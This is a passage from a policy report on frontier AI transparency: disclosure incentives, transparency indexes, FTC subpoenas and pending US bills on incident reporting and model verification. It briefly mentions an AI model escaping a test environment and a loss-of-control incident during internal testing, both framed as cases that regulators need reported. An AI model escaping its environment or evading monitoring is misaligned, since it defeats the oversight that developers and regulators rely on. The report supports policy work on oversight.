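The study's main weakness is its coding. Claude models did the first pass and the reliability checks, so Anthropic's models helped to assess Anthropic's documents. Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% and the strict rate from 67% to 64%. The exact lenient rate is therefore uncertain, although anyone can check the individual examples against the texts Zhu released.

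A redline, a copy that marks every edit, mostly solves the problem. Anthropic published one for five of its seven later versions, but not for its largest revision, version 3.0. That revision contained 86 material changes, and its announcement did not identify 27 of them. California requires a company to justify a material change to its framework, and the EU code requires a change log, but a company could satisfy either requirement with a general description. Zhu argues that companies should have to list each change and its direction.

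### Where the measures agree and conflict

Both indexes put Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ahead of the other five frontier developers that both graded. Researchers using quite different methods also found that companies say more about what their models can do than about the risks those models pose, and that information about actual harm is scarce. These findings are more reliable than any single score.

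The three assessments disagree most about xAI, which received about 80% in the Transparency Atlas, 14 out of 100 in the Stanford index and a D from the Future of Life Institute. The Stanford team scored Grok 3. For the Atlas, Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documents for the later Grok 4.1, which had a model card. They also gave heavy weight to safety subjects that xAI's cards cover, while a third of the Stanford points were for data, labour and computing. A company that writes in detail about refusals and jailbreaks but reveals almost nothing about how it built its model can therefore score higher in the Atlas than in the Stanford index.

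The evidence about the trend is also mixed. The Stanford scores fell in 2025, but Partnership on AI found progress on information about use, and leading developers' system cards have become very long. One possible explanation is that companies are publishing more about tests and safeguards, which help show that a release was responsible, and less about data and computing, which could help competitors or people suing them.

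### Whether the statements are true

None of these measures checks whether what a company publishes is true. The Stanford researchers gave IBM a point for disclosing the cost of its model, but they did not audit its accounts. In the Transparency Atlas, a detailed description of a safety test would earn full credit even if the company had never run the test. A company that truthfully said it had not run the test could score lower.

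Zhu's study comes closest to a check. It compares what companies said about a revision with the revision itself, which is possible because both texts are public. Checking most claims in a system card would require material held inside the company, such as the original test results, the training data or private estimates like those that led METR to conclude that Anthropic's August report had understated its acceleration.

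Published documents can still expose some contradictions. According to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, AI Lab Watch, a group that tracks developers' safety practices, noticed in 2025 that xAI had breached a safety policy it published in August by releasing its coding model Grok Code Fast 1. This kind of check works best on companies that make specific promises and publish specific results.

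A statement can also be sincere but rest on weak evidence. For example, OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex depended on its belief that the model could not work independently for long periods. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability, and relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. Even if the system card described those tests accurately, they may not have been good enough to show that the model lacked the ability.

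## What regulators need and do not get

A regulator needs safety information to decide, for example, whether a company may release a model or must first repair a safeguard. The table lists six such decisions. The EU AI Office can already demand documents, test a model itself and order changes, so the gaps in the last column are mainly in the United States.

| Decision | Information needed | Present sources | Gap |
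|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a model crosses a danger threshold | A threshold set before testing, full methods and results, and use of a version without safeguards | System cards; tests by CAISI and other outside bodies | Companies can decline government testing, and their cards often do not say what result would have changed the conclusion |
| Whether safeguards hold | Which attacks testers tried, how many worked, and how much misuse gets through after release | System cards; outside testers; risk reports | Companies choose which attacks to report, and the extent of most misuse is unknown |
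| Whether internal deployment is safe | Which models staff use, what those models may do unsupervised, and how often monitoring fails | Confidential summaries sent to California; risk reports; METR's work inside companies | California gets summaries of whatever assessments a company made, without the test results or the model |
| Whether incidents recur | Every serious incident and near miss, with its cause, dates and repair | Company announcements; confidential reports to California; the press | The legal definition leaves out many cases in which nobody was hurt |
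| Whether model weights are secure | Who can copy the weights, the results of security tests, and any theft or attempted theft | Safety frameworks and other company statements | Outsiders check the security only if the company arranges it, and state law treats stolen weights as an incident only if the theft leads to death or injury |
| Whether progress is outrunning oversight | The abilities of unreleased models, planned training runs, and how much AI speeds up research | Loss figures from OpenAI and Anthropic; METR's assessment of Anthropic | Companies decide whether to share this, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

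Testing a finished model can answer only some of these questions. An official who has a model for 30 days can measure how well it finds software flaws and can attack its safeguards, but would not learn whether an employee could copy the weights or whether the company was already using a much stronger model internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends assessing the whole company because risk also comes from computing hardware and from how a company makes decisions, and because a model can do harm without reaching a customer.

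### What Kolt and colleagues would have developers report

The 2024 proposal by Kolt and colleagues is the fullest early plan for filling these gaps. Three of its ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, so it partly reflects what people at a developer thought developers could accept. The proposal divides safety information into three categories.

| Category | What developers would report | Recipients |
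|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and planned training runs, computing power, data, training methods, and how people use the model | Governments |
| Risks and harms | Test results from before and after release, with the code and data behind them; incidents and near misses; evidence of dangerous abilities | Governments, independent experts, and developers that file reports of their own |
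| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, security standards, staff screening, and cases where the company's procedures failed or it did not adopt them | The same |

Regulators would also benefit from reports of near misses. If a monitor stops a model halfway through escaping a test environment, nobody is hurt, but a regulator who learned of five such cases in a year would know that the test environments were weak. Kolt and colleagues found that public databases of AI incidents recorded harm from released systems and did not track near misses.

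Their list for cybersecurity would fill most of the gap on model weights. Developers would tell the government which flaws they know of in the software and hardware they use, why they keep using those products, and where their data centres are. They would also report the results of break-in attempts by hired testers, along with any real breach or insider leak. The same information would be very useful to a thief, so a government should collect it only if it can protect it.

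Kolt and colleagues want a government body that receives safety information to have good information security, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. No American body clearly has all of these. CAISI has technical staff, but it is small and cannot block a release. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to produce documents, but its main work is consumer protection and competition. The NSA is used to keeping secrets, but it has published nothing about the models it has reviewed. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending different information to different specialist agencies, which would work better here than waiting for one ideal recipient.

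The deadline for a developer's report could be tied to a model's release or to its capabilities. A release deadline is easy to define but comes too late for a model that staff have used for months. A capability deadline is better in principle, but someone has to notice that the model has reached the capability. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested an earlier deadline. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), under his proposal companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. A regulator could use that time to read the assessment.

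### Why companies can gain from silence

Kolt and colleagues thought that developers could begin by reporting voluntarily. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed how, under certain conditions, companies could end up disclosing even bad news without a law requiring it.

Suppose each company knows the quality of its product, a number from 0 to 100, and every number is equally likely. Buyers pay whatever they expect the quality to be. A company can prove its quality or stay silent, but it cannot lie. If every company stayed silent, buyers would pay 50, the average. Every company above 50 would then gain by disclosing. Buyers would realise that the remaining companies were all below 50 and pay them only 25, so the companies between 25 and 50 would disclose too. This continues until every company above 0 has disclosed and buyers assume that any silent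 company's quality is 0.

The result changes if disclosure has a cost. Let the cost be 10, and let t be the quality at which a company earns the same either way. If it discloses, it earns t − 10. If it stays silent, it earns the average quality of the silent companies, which is t/2 because their qualities run from 0 to t:

t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20

Disclosing costs a company 10. A company at 30 discloses because it earns 20 by doing so and would earn only 10 by staying silent. A company at 15 stays silent because disclosing would earn it only 5. The cut-off is always twice the cost of disclosing, so the one company in five below 20 stays silent. If disclosing cost 25, half of all companies would stay silent.

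If quality means the safety of an AI model, the argument depends on outsiders being able to check what a company discloses. If a company at 10 could claim to be at 90 without being caught, readers would have no reason to believe anyone who claimed 90, and a company that really was at 90 would gain nothing by disclosing it. Outsiders can repeat many capability tests, but they usually can't check claims about internal monitoring or unreleased models.

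Readers also have to know that the company has something to disclose. A developer may be silent because it never ran a test and so has no result to hide. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to publish test results could make this worse by leading some companies to avoid rigorous tests. A disclosure law therefore works better if it also requires the tests or lets someone else run them.

The 1981 argument also needs readers who notice silence. Suppose that only half of buyers do, and the other half assume that a silent company is average and pay 50:

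t − 10 = ½ × t/2 + ½ × 50, so t ≈ 47

Nearly half of companies would now stay silent, compared with a fifth before. A third would stay silent even if disclosure were free. Inattention is probably common, since most chatbot users will never look for the system card.

Even attentive customers may not care about the risks that most concern a regulator. A hospital has good reason to ask how often a model gives wrong medical advice, but much less reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, since most of the victims would not be its patients. A developer may therefore lose few sales by saying little about that risk.

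Some disclosures also carry more risk for a company than others. Publishing a model's release date carries almost none, but publishing an account of a serious failure can bring a lawsuit, and publishing a training method can help every competitor. The companies with the most valuable methods may have the most to lose. When a company withholds information, readers can't easily tell whether it is hiding bad news or protecting a valuable method. Readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic had this problem with the redactions.

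Several of Kolt and colleagues' proposals would change these incentives. Legal protection for companies that report in good faith would lower the cost of disclosure, as would hiding a company's name from competitors when it reports an incident. They also suggest a kind of bond. Each developer would pay money in advance and get it back gradually as it reported in good faith. If a silent company lost a bond of 5 in the original example, only companies below 10 would stay silent:

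t − 10 = t/2 − 5, so t = 10

A bond of 10 would lead every company to disclose. A fine for not disclosing works the same way if it is large enough. California's maximum penalty is small compared with what a developer could lose in a major lawsuit. Neither a bond nor a fine would prevent false reports unless someone checked them.

### Objections to requiring more

Developers' first concern is usually trade secrets. Kolt and colleagues answer that companies can leave many of them out. An incident report could describe what a model did without revealing its architecture, training methods or data. For anything more sensitive, *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. This is a good answer for incidents and safeguards but a weaker one for the pace of progress, because the best evidence that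 a company is speeding up may be the methods it is using to do so. A regulator would have to see those methods, and a single leak could spread them to every competitor.

Matt Perault makes the case for small companies in *AI Model Facts*, published on the website of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups. He explains that a large company can hand a disclosure rule to its lawyers, but a start-up may have none. Because the rules often punish mistakes, the start-up has to spend money making sure its answers are complete. If each state had different rules, it would have to do this many times.

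Perault would instead require a short fact sheet with the model's release date, knowledge cutoff, supported languages, the company's location, links to its terms of service, and perhaps scores on standard tests. A start-up could fill this in quickly, but only the test scores could help with any of the six decisions in the table.

A better way to protect small companies is to exempt them. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would apply only to developers above the computing threshold in California's law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill's stricter duties would begin at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Very few start-ups would meet those conditions. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, who introduced the bill with Trahan, said this would let smaller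 innovators spend their time on new technology. However, the revenue test would also exempt a company from the stricter duties if it spent $2 billion on research but had almost nothing to sell, even if its internal models were among the most capable anywhere.

Perault also argues that some disclosure rules violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement for companies to assess how their products might expose children to harmful material. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement for social media companies to report on how they moderate content. Perault expects courts to treat requirements to forecast AI risk the same way, and says the limits apply even when only the government sees the report.

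Exempting small companies does not answer this objection. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of a legal challenge by asking for facts, such as the date of an incident or the result of a test, more often than for opinions about future danger. Requiring companies to let officials use a model would probably also be easier to defend than requiring them to write an assessment of it. But any law that requires companies to explain why they consider a risk acceptable could face a challenge.

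Another objection, made in the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, is that adequate tests do not yet exist and nobody can say when a model has been tested enough to be called safe. The FRONTIER Act would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess the largest developers. It does not name particular tests, and the organisations could improve their methods over time. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers it the most promising bill to date partly for this reason. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the idea of such organisations, likes that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable.

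A drawback of this approach is that if two verifiers used different tests, a regulator could not easily compare the companies they had assessed. The July bill's standard also leaves a lot to judgement, because a developer's precautions would be adequate if the expected benefits of its model outweighed the catastrophic risk, and a verifier would have to estimate both. But the objection that the science is too young is much weaker against disclosure than against safety standards, because a law can leave the choice of tests open and still require a company to report which ones it ran, what they found and what would have changed its conclusion.

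Agencies may also lack the staff to use what they receive. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would let companies release them anyway if it missed its deadline. The rule's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's capacity. If CAISI could properly test six models a year and companies released ten, four would reach the public without a finished evaluation.

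Private testers cannot immediately fill the shortfall. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must do the checking at first because no private market for it exists yet. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

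More funding would meet this objection, and the amount need not be enormous. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, few enough that government assessments could be faster and more independent than private ones. The companies could pay, as they will for New York's new office. Reports can also be useful long after they arrive. If a company told a regulator in March that its monitoring was working and an incident in June showed otherwise, investigators could go back to the March report.

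### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The FTC is already compelling some disclosure without a new law. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, in an investigation it began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that it also asked for marketing materials and planned to seek testimony from both companies' top executives. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

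The request for marketing materials matters because it lets investigators compare a company's public claims with its internal records. Researchers who study system cards cannot make this comparison, and voluntary reviewers can make it only as far as the company allows.

The government could learn a great deal from the FTC's inquiry about past incidents and whether safeguards worked as the companies said. The inquiry is less likely to cover the security of model weights or the speed of AI research, because the FTC is investigating possible harm to consumers. It also focuses on past events, so it would not give officials regular warning of new problems. The public may see little of the evidence unless the agency brings a case.

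The FTC has another power that would suit regular monitoring better. Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to provide information for a study without accusing them of anything. In 2024 the FTC announced that it was using this power to study investments in AI and had given Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI 45 days to answer. It could presumably also use it to ask developers about incidents or internal deployment, but it would still need staff who could judge the answers.

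### Proposals for a federal regulator

Three bills would create a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December. All three would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place. Several narrower bills would help with particular gaps.

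| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Gaps it would do most to close |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July; Trahan published a revised outline in November | Incidents and weight security, with some reporting on internal use |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Danger thresholds and safeguards, before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft published on 2 December | Danger thresholds, safeguards, internal deployment and the pace of progress |
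| American AI Security Act | Introduced on 10 November | Danger thresholds, for government readers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced on 23 July | Incidents, but not those that occur during testing |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Proposed | The pace of progress |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three main bills. It sets no binding federal safety standards, but its reporting requirements are its strength. As introduced in July, it would require developers to report any theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them, even if no one was hurt. They would also have to report a loss of control that caused no injury, so the Hugging Face attack might have been reportable. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an article on the forum LessWrong, notes that the reporting deadline fell from 15 days in an earlier draft to 72 hours. Large developers would also have to report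 catastrophic risks from models they used internally.

Developers in the bill's top tier, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time, which would make developers' claims easier to check than any published document could. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could restrict the model. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

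The July version would also have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risk. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November that would keep stronger state protections and override weaker ones. Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill with Trahan, had not formally joined the new version by early December.

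A reporting law can miss major incidents if it defines them narrowly. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the best-known recent incident. The bill would require companies to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and would let the department order a shutdown. But it excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others. It apparently would not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which began during an internal test of an unreleased model.

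Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is stricter. A company would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the assessments. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a licensing system. A company that did not provide the evidence would not get a licence and would lose all the revenue from the release, so it would have a strong financial reason to answer questions about thresholds and safeguards. Because the requirement is tied to release, it would have much less effect on models that a company only uses internally.

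The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler, would replace the voluntary review under the June executive order with a compulsory one, and give the task to the NSA. Developers would have to hand over a model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to look for dangerous abilities not only in cybersecurity, as under the order, but also in chemical, biological and radiological weapons. A company would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but could release its model if the agency ran out of time. The public might learn no more than it does now.

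Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three main bills. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties. Under the later draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

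Embedded evaluators would give regulators more of the information they lack than any report could. They could see which models staff were using and ask for the test results behind a summary. Amodei has similarly proposed giving independent evaluators almost the same access as employees. But evaluators who work inside a company every day may come to see its problems as the company does. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would at least work for the government, so the company could not end the arrangement if it disliked their findings.

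The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of progress. It would let CAISI make a company set limits on how fast its models' abilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them, and keep to those limits. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. To enforce a limit on how fast abilities grow, CAISI would need regular measurements of unreleased models. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a more modest bill announced by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would have CAISI track how far AI systems can do AI research on their own.

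The FRONTIER Act, like the state laws, concentrates on catastrophic risk, so some other harms would still receive little attention. A September paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that industry proposals for outside assessment mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harm to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Unequal performance across groups of people was the problem model cards were invented to reveal. Bogen, who co-wrote the paper, also argues that outside testers cannot change how companies behave unless someone has other tools to make companies act on the findings.

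None of these bills has become law, and any that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is still unclear what form the new majority's work on AI will take, and that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel because it could reduce their authority.

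Hashim considers timing the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so a law passed in January 2027 would not take full effect until the middle of 2028. Anthropic published three full system cards between June and November 2026, and at that rate it would publish about nine more during those 18 months. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the law passed, but would have to decide when to use that power with little more information than officials have today.
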